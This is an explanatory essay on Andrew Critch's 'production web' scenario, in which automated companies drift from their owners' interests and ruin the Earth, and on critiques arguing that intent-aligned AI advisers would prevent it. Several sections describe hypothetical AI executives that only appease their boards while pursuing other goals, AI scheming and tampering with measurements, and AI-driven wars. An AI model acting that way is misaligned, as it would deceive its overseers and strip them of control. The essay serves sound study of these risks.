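# Human ownership, aligned AI and the production-web extinction story

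## The production-web story

The production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that supply one another and can run without human workers or customers. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in a 2021 online essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He offered it as a way AI could lead to human extinction without any single system, company or government causing it. Most earlier research on such dangers dealt with one powerful AI system that escapes human control. Critch's scenario is multipolar, meaning that it has many powerful actors, none of which can dictate to the rest. It ends in a side-effect extinction, in which everybody dies from unintended damage such as the loss of farmland, water or breathable air.

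The dispute over the story is mainly about the people who own these companies. They would die with everyone else, and they would presumably have capable AI systems of their own to warn them.

### From management software to a ruined Earth

Critch's main version of the story, labelled 1a, begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build "management assistants", programs that analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can leave nearly all their work to the software, which directs their staff and handles conflicts between them. The tools spread through almost every industry and take over management jobs, including the chief executive's at some firms. Companies that don't adopt them begin to fall behind, so all companies face pressure to automate.

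The most automated firms negotiate faster and can handle more deals at once, and they start trading with one another. Critch places them in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, alongside a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company whose robots can build almost anything given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms make everything that any of them needs. One firm develops an "engineer-assistant" that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most companies in the web. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages, and the shops are full of cheap goods.

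The companies' objectives are harder to identify. Critch loosely describes each company as maximising production in its sector, but its true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practice early in the boom. Regulators fall behind. Human-run banks are too slow for trade between automated firms, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail. The courts offer little help because competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which mainly targets companies that leave consumers worse off, and these companies sell consumers more goods at lower prices.

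The companies still have boards of directors, who worry because they cannot tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are at odds with human survival, the factories are too widespread, too well defended and too involved in supplying basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies then no longer need to keep people content, and less and less of their activity benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but the machines don't, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

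### Why the order of events does not matter to Critch

Critch retells the story with the roles changed. In 1b, coding assistants first replace engineers and chief technology officers, and only later does a company in the web build software that takes over management decisions. In 1c, some banks adapt by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries give way or lose significance. No government can shut the web down without a civil war.

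All of these are examples of what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a process that reaches the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the path and the rest follow, and different people can take the front without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to separate that friend from the group.

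Critch treats competitive pressure to produce as the production web's control loop, a feedback mechanism that holds the process on course. Faster ways of producing drive out slower ones, including human labour. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, whether digital currencies replace the banks or the banks automate themselves, and whether the change is fast or slow. In a fast version, 1d, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, win the public over with free houses, and by the second year are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

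Critch therefore concludes that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company may leave the process running, so people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or find ways for firms to cooperate more. He considers work on individual systems and work on the pressure between them complementary. He also advises against thinking of a RAAP as an agent with aims of its own.

Part of this story predates Critch, who credits the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with the 2016 term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch adds the claim that the steps are interchangeable. His variants illustrate this claim but don't test it, because he gave 1a, 1b and 1c the same last paragraph. They make it easier to believe that full automation could arrive by several routes, but the order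 of automation has no bearing on whether a fully automated economy would then ruin the Earth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how such catastrophes might unfold, similarly argues that extinction scenarios are useful when their assumptions are explicit, but that each step needs its own evidence. It also argues that far less evidence is needed to show that a failure can spread than to show that humanity could never recover from it.

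### Owners, boards and automated executives

To judge that last step, we need to know who in the story acts for whom. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a board, an owner or a government. The word comes from the law of agency. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a principal in this sense need not be human, since a corporation is also a legal person and acts through its board. AI developers have adopted the term. Anthropic, for instance, counts itself, the operators who build products on its model Claude, and the end users as Claude's principals.

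An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants and does not deceive the principal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of Critch's main critics on this subject, gave the core of this definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, describing such a system as "trying to do what you want it to do". Because the definition concerns motive, an intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, and it can faithfully serve a principal whose wishes are bad for other people.

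Title here means legal ownership, whether or not the owner can direct what is owned. Effective control means the ability to change what a company, machine or state does in time for the change to matter. Ordinary companies already separate the two. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many American companies, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do. The stockholders put up the money and bear the risk, and *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note on Delaware law, describes the directors as their agents, with a duty to act in their best interests.

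In a hypothetical bakery chain, the board appoints an AI system as chief executive. The board is the system's principal, and the shareholders own the company. At first the system brings every large contract to the monthly board meeting for approval. Rival chains move faster, so the directors tell the system to sign contracts itself and report afterwards. A few years later they learn that the chain now depends on a single automated flour supplier, and that the mills it used to buy from have closed. The directors can still dismiss the system, and the shareholders still own the company, but no vote can get flour from another supplier by the next morning. The board and shareholders have lost effective control of the flour supply, even though the system followed its instructions throughout.

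Critch's directors in 1a are in a worse position, because they do not even know whether their systems are acting in their interests. Critch leaves it unclear how far those systems were intent-aligned to begin with, and much of the later argument starts from that ambiguity.

### Later versions and "unintentional omnicide"

Critch revised the story with Stuart Russell, a fellow computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of harms that AI could do to whole societies, places the story under "diffusion of responsibility", the class of harms for which no one group is primarily accountable. In this version, the companies pursue a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. The decisive step comes when the loop closes, after which neither production nor consumption gives any company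 in the web a reason to protect human well-being.

The ending is more open than in 2021. People have to decide when and how to physically stop the web. In the best case they succeed, but face decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst case they end up in a military conflict with the companies, or perish before they can organise a defence. As a precedent for harm without a culprit, Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They acknowledge that people stepped in and reversed the damage, so the precedent supports the story's diffuse cause but not its irreversible ending.

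In a 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch renamed the outcome "extinction by industrial dehumanization" and gave it a probability of about 50 per cent. He separates a machine economy from a human economy. Mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight belong to the machine economy because machines need them in order to exist. Health care, agriculture, education and entertainment serve only people, and in his account these industries languish while the others flourish.

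The most recent restatement is *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), co-written by Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, first by whether the killing was intended. They divide the intended cases by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. They call the rest "unintentional omnicide" and include among them a new story of an economy that stops needing people.

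The story starts with language models that handle business correspondence in 2026 and humanoid robots that become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, and by 2028 or 2029 they are debating whether robots are sentient and deserve moral rights. More and more jurisdictions grant certain robots legal rights on a par with those of humans. AI systems advise politicians who all but promise to follow the advice without question, and in some countries AI systems later hold office themselves. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Humans are now a minority of customers and voters. In region after region, farmland earns more when it is used for solar panels and other machine infrastructure than for crops. People protest without effect, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Farming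 is abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

Ownership changes more in the 2025 version than in 1a, where the boards keep their seats and the shareholders keep their shares. In the 2025 version, some countries ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots, and only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically as robot owners, so most of humanity loses title as well as effective control. That route depends on a legal change that has not begun. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no AI system yet has legal personhood, and the law currently traces the actions of AI systems back to legal persons. The killing of violent protesters also fits poorly in a category that excludes any intent to kill, although hunger and other side effects cause most of the deaths. Critch and Tsimerman wrote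 the scenario for readers who ask how AI could kill everyone at all, and they present it as a possibility that people can work to avoid.

### Three objections and one reply

Sceptics can accept most of the automation in these stories and still reject the ending. They make three arguments. The first is that owners would object. Shareholders, directors and officials need food, water and air like anybody else, so companies that serve them would not destroy those things, as Christiano argued in reply to the 2021 essay. The second is that an intent-aligned system that foresaw the danger would act as an AI defender, warning its principal and helping to stop it. The third is that industry would give up so little by keeping the planet habitable that competition could not force anyone to ruin it.

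Defenders of the story answer all of this by arguing that principals may lose effective control even while they keep their titles, their votes and AI systems aligned with their interests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, makes a recent version of this argument in a passage on harms outside its scope. According to the framework, each handover of human judgment to AI agents can look reasonable and remain well controlled, but together they can still add up to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence by small steps.

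## Why firms that serve their shareholders would not kill them

Critch posted the production-web essay on 31 March 2021. Paul Christiano replied by asking when and why a company would stop serving its shareholders if the AI systems running it were aligned with them. He did not dispute that firms could automate completely and produce at close to maximum efficiency, but he argued that such firms could still hand their proceeds to their owners.

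### The missing decision

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the story described an ordinary failure of single-single alignment, the intent alignment of one system with one principal. In her view, the management assistants did not share the goals of the people who used and owned them. Critch asked how she could tell, since a bad ending does not prove that any particular system was badly aligned. He offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made any decision she chose.

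Christiano found few decisions to pick from in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which gives each company an objective, loosely "maximizing production", but never shows a chief executive choosing production over the people it works for. He asked how a company comes to pursue that objective if none of the systems inside it cares about production for its own sake, and why a firm would lose control of its resources and become unable to distribute them to shareholders. He read Critch's remark about large, opaque networks of parameters as a plain statement that the firms are misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but accepted "misaligned".

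Much of the objection rests on a distinction between producing things and deciding what they are for. Suppose two fully automated construction companies buy from the same suppliers, work at the same speed and reinvest nearly everything they earn, but one will pay its shareholders whenever they ask, while the other is run by a system that treats buildings as an end in themselves. For years their rivals could not tell them apart, and competition would not favour either. Christiano granted that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, but it does not determine what anyone eventually does with the savings.

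A system that pursues production for its own sake must therefore come from somewhere else. Perhaps someone who wanted production as a means delegated it to a system that treats production as an end, which is a single-single alignment failure. Or perhaps the network as a whole has acquired a goal that none of its members has, in which case Critch would need to describe that goal and how it arose.

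Christiano compared the production web with people who trade with one another today. They also produce a lot, and those who produce more gain influence, but most of what they make ends up as things people want. He thought that, if anything, the world makes too little. Critch was less confident about the present. He thought humanity was on a slippery slope, and said that many people feel used by their employers in ways unrelated to their own values. Christiano replied that the economy does serve managers, investors and skilled workers better than ordinary workers. That is a serious complaint, but Critch's story depends on firms failing their shareholders too.

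Christiano could think of two explanations for the point in the story where companies stop benefiting humanity. Aligned chief executives might have handed their work to unaligned successors, which would again make this a story about single-single alignment. Or the chief executives might still want to help people but fear that they would lose their place in the market if they did. Christiano asked what they would be giving up in that case, since a company can gather resources as fast as its rivals and let its shareholders decide later how to use them.

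Christiano had the same difficulty with the story's ending. The machines still get their factories and electricity, so the companies must be solving hard supply problems. Aligned systems would presumably work as hard to supply food and oxygen once those ran short. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board, since the outcome would be a catastrophe for the machines' aims too. Christiano allowed that even aligned systems might be unable to see the danger, but found this hard to judge without knowing how the process worked.

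One reader questioned whether companies aim to benefit shareholders even now, since they generally aim to raise the value of their shares. A company can raise its share price while harming a shareholder who lives in a town it poisons, is a customer it locks in and exploits, or owns shares in a rival it destroys for a small gain. Critch's story can therefore lead to harm even if every system follows its instructions. But directors who ask for a higher share price do not want to die for it, so a system would cause extinction this way only if it ignored the obvious purpose of its instructions or failed to see the danger.

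### The automated chief executive

Critch answered that the boards themselves give the decisive order, much as the directors of the bakery chain did. The directors correct the automated chief executive's course at meetings he calls "alignment check-ins". To keep up with rivals, the board tells the system to act more and more often without these meetings. The system might warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. The system has obeyed them throughout, and the company now makes many more trade-offs that they would rather have avoided.

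Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. But neither the boards nor their AI systems reach a deal, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle. He calls the result a bargaining failure, an outcome that all parties consider worse than one they could have agreed on. He had thought this reading of the essay was obvious, but conceded that he should have made it more explicit.

The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain by refusing to cooperate but end up worse off if both refuse. Suppose two companies each have half of a market. If one board drops its check-ins, its company takes most of the other's customers. If both boards drop them, each company still has half the market, but neither board knows what its company is doing. Each board wins more business by dropping the check-ins, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if they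 kept them, but each would need to be sure that the other was doing so.

Over time, Critch argued, this process favours companies that use their resources only to acquire more over companies that also care about, say, people having good relationships with their children. Companies agree on simple objectives such as raising production, but fail to agree on complicated ones such as safeguarding human values. The machines gradually become less aligned with human values, and by the time food and oxygen run short, they are too misaligned to make a serious effort to supply either. Each board approves its own company's steps along the way while wishing the others would hold back.

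Critch has now named a decision, which is that the directors stop checking the system. But they do not tell it to withhold dividends or use up the drinking water, and he still has to explain why less checking would lead it to do those things.

Christiano's explanation was misalignment. He saw a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent in a system that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. He would expect this if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies handed such decisions to existing machine-learning systems. He compared it to someone who takes another person's belongings and won't return them on request. If the owner's only safeguard is a daily check that makes fast work impossible, he argued, the person holding the belongings is misaligned. So is anyone who behaves well only under inspection,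 knowing that their other actions will lead to the owner's death.

If Christiano is right, the boards face a much milder dilemma. A trustworthy chief executive would still want its owners alive between meetings, however rare the meetings became. The boards would not need a treaty either, because a company can benefit its shareholders without its rivals' consent. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but he thought the most obvious improvement on the story was for companies to actually benefit their shareholders.

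Another reader suggested that Critch and Christiano had different check-ins in mind. If one team can complete a check-in within a couple of days, a system that needs it is only slightly misaligned at the start, as Critch believed. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The reader guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as AI grows more capable. Critch may expect them to remain fairly easy, but still to put firms at too great a disadvantage once competitors skip them.

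Christiano's verdict also depends on what the system knows, because in his examples it understands that its actions will kill its owners and carries on. If thousands of companies cause the damage together, however, each system might fail to see it, and could then help ruin the Earth while still being intent-aligned. His objection is therefore strongest where the damage is slow and easy to measure, as in most of Critch's ending, where farmland and drinking water disappear gradually and a capable chief executive would notice. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, added that governments with honest AI advisers would act on warnings of such damage.

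### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat it as a quantity, or as the process of increasing that quantity, because he expected researchers to find ways of improving alignment and not ways of guaranteeing that it is perfect. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, and gave an example:

1^1,000,000 = 1

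0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44

The second result is effectively zero. The example applies to a chain in which each step inherits the errors of the one before. Suppose an AI system designs its successor, which designs another, and each keeps 99.99 per cent of its predecessor's fidelity to the owners. After about 6,900 generations, half of the original fidelity is gone. Errors do not compound this way in a system that goes back to the owners' actual wishes every time it acts. If each of a million decisions falls short by 0.01 per cent, the average decision is still 99.99 per cent right.

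Check-ins can stop errors from building up. If the owners restored full fidelity after every thousand steps in the chain, fidelity would never fall below about 90 per cent, but without those corrections it would keep falling. So Critch's arithmetic supports his story if the automated chief executives are drifting and nobody corrects them, but it gives no reason to think that they drift.

Critch considered whether errors might shrink by themselves, because systems that are aligned well enough would converge on perfect alignment. He doubted that many systems would start close enough for this to happen, or that anyone could define "close enough" without considering the other parties a system has to bargain with.

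Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, and thought even a single number would oversimplify it, but this made little difference to his objection. He argued that the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their principals and don't care. He called that very misaligned on any scale, and said the story is risky precisely to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

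A third reader tried to construct a case in which slight misalignment is fatal. Two AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to control of resources. Their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. If the only such equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources, they make the Earth uninhabitable. The reader doubted that this would happen, because a system that chose its strategy by predicting what humans would approve of would avoid that contest, and systems so bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too. The example shows that two mostly aligned systems could in principle produce a disaster together, but it assumes that ruin is the only equilibrium, which is what Critch needs to establish.

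Critch expected companies to deploy a system once it was aligned reliably enough to give its users a competitive advantage. That is a lower standard than being reliable enough for a world economy that keeps humans alive. Christiano saw a tension with Critch's earlier view that reliability is practically the only factor in decisions to deploy a technology, because people in the story adopt less reliably aligned systems for their greater capability, and the shareholders end up with no profits. Critch replied that a technology only has to reach a certain threshold of reliability before people use it.

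Christiano nevertheless shared some of this worry. He thought many users would be fairly happy with a misaligned system that pleases the board and passes the best audits people can understand, so commercial incentives might not lead companies to align their systems well enough to be safe. He therefore wanted more research on alignment. Critch believed large companies would work hard on alignment anyway, and wanted additional researchers to study how companies and countries could bargain with one another.

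### The savings example

Critch also argues that if companies that reinvest everything outgrow companies that spend some of their income on people, the spenders should eventually lose all their influence. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone defines alignment. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He imagined a world in which the average saving rate is 99 per cent and one owner saves 95 per cent. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

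A simple model gives a smaller loss. Every owner earns the same rate of return, r, on their capital. An owner who saves a fraction s of this income has capital that grows at the rate s × r, while the world's capital grows at S × r, where S is the average saving rate. By the time the world economy has grown by a factor of G, the owner's capital has grown by a factor of G^(s/S). Dividing this by G gives the change in the owner's share:

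G^(s/S − 1)

With Christiano's numbers, the exponent is about −0.04, so the owner keeps 69 per cent of the original share. Christiano gave no formula for his own figure. In this model, an owner would lose half the original share only if the saving rate fell to about 91.5 per cent. The economy would take about 312 years to grow 10,000-fold at 3 per cent a year, and about 35 years at 30 per cent.

| Owner's saving rate (average 99%) | Final share as a multiple of the original | Final capital as a multiple of the original |
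|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 4,300 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 105 |
| 25% | 0.001 | 10 |

The result depends heavily on how much the owner spends. At a saving rate of 50 per cent, she keeps only about a hundredth of her original share. The last row is closer to present behaviour, since Christiano put the current global saving rate at 25 per cent. But he chose a rate of 95 per cent because he expected human safety and today's quality of life to cost little compared with the income of such a rich economy.

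Even the owner who saves half her income ends up 105 times richer and can spend 105 times as much. A smaller share endangers her mainly when she competes with richer buyers for something scarce. For example, if the price of farmland rose in proportion to the size of the economy, her capital would buy only about a hundredth of the land it once did.

The model assumes that nobody seizes her property, that there is no war and that all owners earn equal returns. The last assumption conflicts most with the automated-chief-executive story. Critch's cautious companies fall behind because check-ins slow them down, which in the model means a lower return on capital. Suppose an owner saves 99 per cent like everyone else, but supervision reduces her return from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. Once the economy has grown 10,000-fold, she is again left with 69 per cent of her original share. If supervision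 cuts her return to 5 per cent, she is left with 1 per cent. Christiano's example therefore shows that owners can afford to spend a little on people, but not that they can afford to supervise their AI systems.

Taxes can make up for lower saving. The owner who saves 95 per cent would keep her share if she received a yearly transfer worth 4 per cent of her capital income and saved all of it. If she saved 50 per cent, she would need a transfer worth 49 per cent. Christiano noted that taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than the small gap in his example. He guessed that Critch imagined low-tax countries winning out. But he expected that to take even longer, and thought war typically takes away property much faster.

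Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early period of competition among many powerful actors, when those who care only about power might quickly overtake the others. To explain how, he turned from companies to whole cultures and imagined one in which a group that puts efficiency ahead of human values gradually gains influence.

### Where the exchange ended

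Critch and Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce and save, and that in the extreme it leads to maximally efficient investment. Critch thought humans could not exist at that extreme, while Christiano thought it did not determine what people would do with the proceeds. They also agreed that competition could cause harm through insecure property rights or through wars between blocs with different saving rates. Christiano concluded that researchers should study the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would negotiate to prevent such wars.

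Critch and Christiano did not resolve why the parts of society devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than their host societies do. Critch's account needs this, because he expected those parts to overwhelm their host societies together. Christiano asked him to imagine manufacturers of the same product in the United States and China. An American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose ground to one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for the United States. Critch replied that highly automated companies negotiate well, so two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies can make profitable deals for their shareholders, so his reply doesn't explain why the shareholders wouldn't benefit.

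Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought that poor intent alignment and poor coordination each make the story much more plausible, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either problem or made it much less severe. Critch accepted this summary. He therefore agreed that much better alignment would make the story far less plausible, but he still doubted that competing companies would wait for it before handing over control.

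## Why aligned AI advisers and governments would step in

Even if no company would slow down by itself, a government could order all of them to. Carl Shulman relied on this in the 2021 exchange when he answered Critch's argument that actors who care only about power might quickly overtake everyone else. He said the governments of the leading countries would have both a reason and the means to prevent this.

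### Shulman's argument

The AI systems in Shulman's argument need only be aligned enough not to blatantly lie to their principals about an approaching extermination of humanity. They needn't have good values or understand everything their principals want. He supposes that governments have such systems as advisers, and that they are far more capable than people. They would tell each government what war or "unregulated AI havens" would probably lead to, including the deaths of its own leaders. Companies with influence over governments would hear the same from their own systems.

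Leaders generally want to live, and Shulman thinks this would be enough to make them step in. Great powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than imminent extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He considers nuclear restraint a better comparison than climate policy, where a government that cuts emissions bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

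The leading powers also produce most of the world's economic output. Shulman put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Those figures give a share of only about 42 per cent, but he seems to have mixed two measures, because the world total looks adjusted for local prices. At market exchange rates, the world economy was about $85 trillion in 2020, which makes the share nearly two-thirds. AI and computing are even more concentrated. Shulman therefore thinks a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to reach a bargain and could give up a lot while staying ahead of everyone smaller.

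Within each country, the AI advisers would defend the government by identifying and helping to suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it. If Shulman is right, the great powers in story 1c would know years earlier where events were heading and would not leave alone the countries whose loose rules attract the automated companies.

Shulman allows one exception, which is that tiny firms and countries might match the superpowers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers could block them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on what happens after people learn to align AI, similarly argues that humanity could probably survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems, so the danger lies in having many more. Suppose an agreement collapses if any party breaks it, and each party independently has a 1 per cent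 chance of doing so each year. The agreement has a 97 per cent chance of surviving the year with three parties, but only about 37 per cent with a hundred.

Shulman also conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to believe that competing corporate boards could cause extinction without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. He thought competition mattered mainly because it would lead people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom.

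Critch asked him for a probability and offered his own. Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology until everyone died, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single actor would take over the world. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers, but by 2024 he had become much more pessimistic.

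### Using aligned AI to reach a deal

Shulman's governments still have to agree with one another, and Critch's story depends on a failure to agree. Vanessa Kosoy thought aligned AI could help with this too, because people could ask systems that reliably serve them to design AI that cooperates well, even if those systems do not cooperate well themselves. She added that an uncooperative system has a reason to turn itself into a cooperative one if it sees even a small chance that others will do the same.

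The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Suppose two systems each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. One of them rewrites itself so that it cooperates only after confirming that the other has made the same change. If the other has not, both still get 1 point, as they would have without the rewrite. If the other has, each gets 2 points more, so when the probability of this is p, the average gain is 2p points. At a probability of 5 per cent the gain is 0.1 points, and the change is worth making if rewriting and checking use up less than that. But a system that could pass the check and then cheat would bring the original dilemma back, so the systems need a reliable way to inspect each other.

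Kosoy thought it plausible, though not certain, that solving single-single alignment would largely solve cooperation too. Shulman doubted for a similar reason that research on cooperation between AI systems was especially useful, since aligned systems could do that research themselves once they were smart enough. He expected the more important coordination problems to arise earlier, between the people developing AI. Those people will not yet have a superhuman negotiator to help them. In 1a, companies are already handing their management to software at that stage.

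Kosoy also argued that aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned AI that people had already deployed, in which case it would have to be safe without losing much capability. She suspected that the strictest form of this requirement was impossible to meet and that aligned systems would need a significant head start.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano had earlier considered whether people could keep their influence when competing with unaligned AI without a treaty. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), he imagined unaligned AI controlling 1 per cent of all resources and people controlling the other 99 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry the groups and the AI end up with equal shares, and people keep 99 per cent of the influence over the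 future.

This works only if a group of people has an equivalent to any strategy that an unaligned AI with similar resources could use to gain influence. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory proofs that the second player in certain games has no winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. The influence people gain also has to be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it. In Christiano's reply to Critch, shareholders could do this with their companies' savings.

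Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail. Aligned AI might be harder to build than unaligned AI, or less capable. People's values might drift, and a persuasive system might manipulate people in ways they could not use against it. Unaligned systems might also gain an advantage by taking reckless risks that people would refuse.

His most important exception for the production web is human fragility, because people have bodily needs that machines do not. Suppose an automated steel company grows faster by dumping its waste in a river. A rival with human owners can copy the method and make them richer, but if they drink from the same river, they also lose their water. The symmetry between the two companies breaks down because the pollution harms only the human owners.

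However, people with 99 per cent of the world's resources can stop the steel company instead of copying it. This would use some of those resources and require the kind of enforcement that Shulman describes. Strategy-stealing helps explain why people would keep enough power to enforce a rule protecting the river, but they would still have to enforce it. A large share of resources also wouldn't help much if a small actor could kill everyone with a weapon that nobody could defend against.

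### Advisers, voters and shareholders in 2025

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and three colleagues reopened the dispute in 2025 with a paper on gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces people, this dependence weakens, even if every AI system does what its designers intended. They thought this could plausibly end in human extinction.

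Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered with an updated version of Kosoy's and Christiano's arguments. If people solve single-single alignment cheaply, he expected them to ask their AI systems what would happen under various ways of running companies and governments. If the systems predicted that one arrangement would leave people with no power, people would choose another. AI representatives would look after the interests of shareholders and voters, who could then vote to change course.

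Some organisations might still depart from their purpose while obeying the letter of the law. Greenblatt expected everyone else to learn of this from their own AI advisers and to restrain those organisations through the courts or by other means. Even if some escaped restraint, they would probably end up with only part of the world's resources. This argument assumes that votes and court orders still bind organisations that no longer need human labour.

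Greenblatt's argument depends less on cooperation than Shulman's does. Shareholders, directors and officials all want to keep their power, so he expected each to reject any change that would take it away, whatever the others did. He accepted that people might deceive one another, and that some might use AI systems loyal only to them to seize power. But he doubted that very powerful people would wait to ask for advice until the organisations they ran had misled them.

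Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, thought complete disempowerment unlikely as long as three conditions held:

- AI systems do not lie outrageously to their makers or tamper with measurements.
- AI does not receive strong rights, especially property rights, before people are fairly confident that it is aligned.
- No war breaks out that has a decent chance of destroying humanity.

Roger was not very confident that AI advisers would be honest. He put the chance of scheming by AI that can replace people at about 20 per cent. Even without scheming, he saw about a 10 per cent chance of outrageous lying and tampering despite some effort to prevent it. Together these give about a 28 per cent chance that the advisers are unreliable, in which case his argument for safety fails at its starting point.

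One of the paper's authors replied that people could become seriously disempowered even if Roger's conditions held. Companies can do a lot of harm through ruthless optimisation and misleading but technically true statements. The author expected the condition about rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to give AI more power over decisions. In Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 story, it fails in law too, and robots become legal persons.

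Greenblatt and Roger both thought that power becoming concentrated among a few people was much more likely than everyone losing it. Greenblatt said this should not reassure the typical person. But whether a few people stay in charge matters greatly for the extinction story, because they need a habitable planet too.

Greenblatt did think it at least somewhat plausible that explosive industrial growth could cause extreme environmental damage, even to the point of boiling the oceans, which is close to Critch's ending. But he doubted that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry had grown that far.

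*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the same paper, asks whether people could deal with such problems as they emerge. It estimates that these problems are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might increase their effective control by handling difficult problems better. A government could well benefit in this way if its AI monitored pollution and closed factories before the damage spread. The benefit depends on the AI being aligned and on people being able to tell that it is.

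### Advisers that are bad at bargaining

Critch's 2021 essay also included war stories in which AI systems make hair-trigger commitments to fight. Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, adapted one of these stories, "Flash War", to show how honest advisers could lead their principals into disaster.

In his version, governments hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems make hair-trigger threats, tell their governments what they have done, and sincerely argue that it is the best strategy. They do not expect catastrophe. Something then sets off the threats. Either the war moves too fast for people to intervene, or leaders decide their best chance is to leave the systems in charge. Because the systems are bad at bargaining and remain unsure of each other's resolve, they fight until humanity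 is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery. The systems on each side believe throughout that they are doing what is best for their principals.

Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems this incompetent. If AI had become powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. Bargaining between such systems could still end in mutual destruction, but their forecasts should be calibrated (events given a 10 per cent chance should happen about 10 per cent of the time), so on average the disaster should not come as a great surprise.

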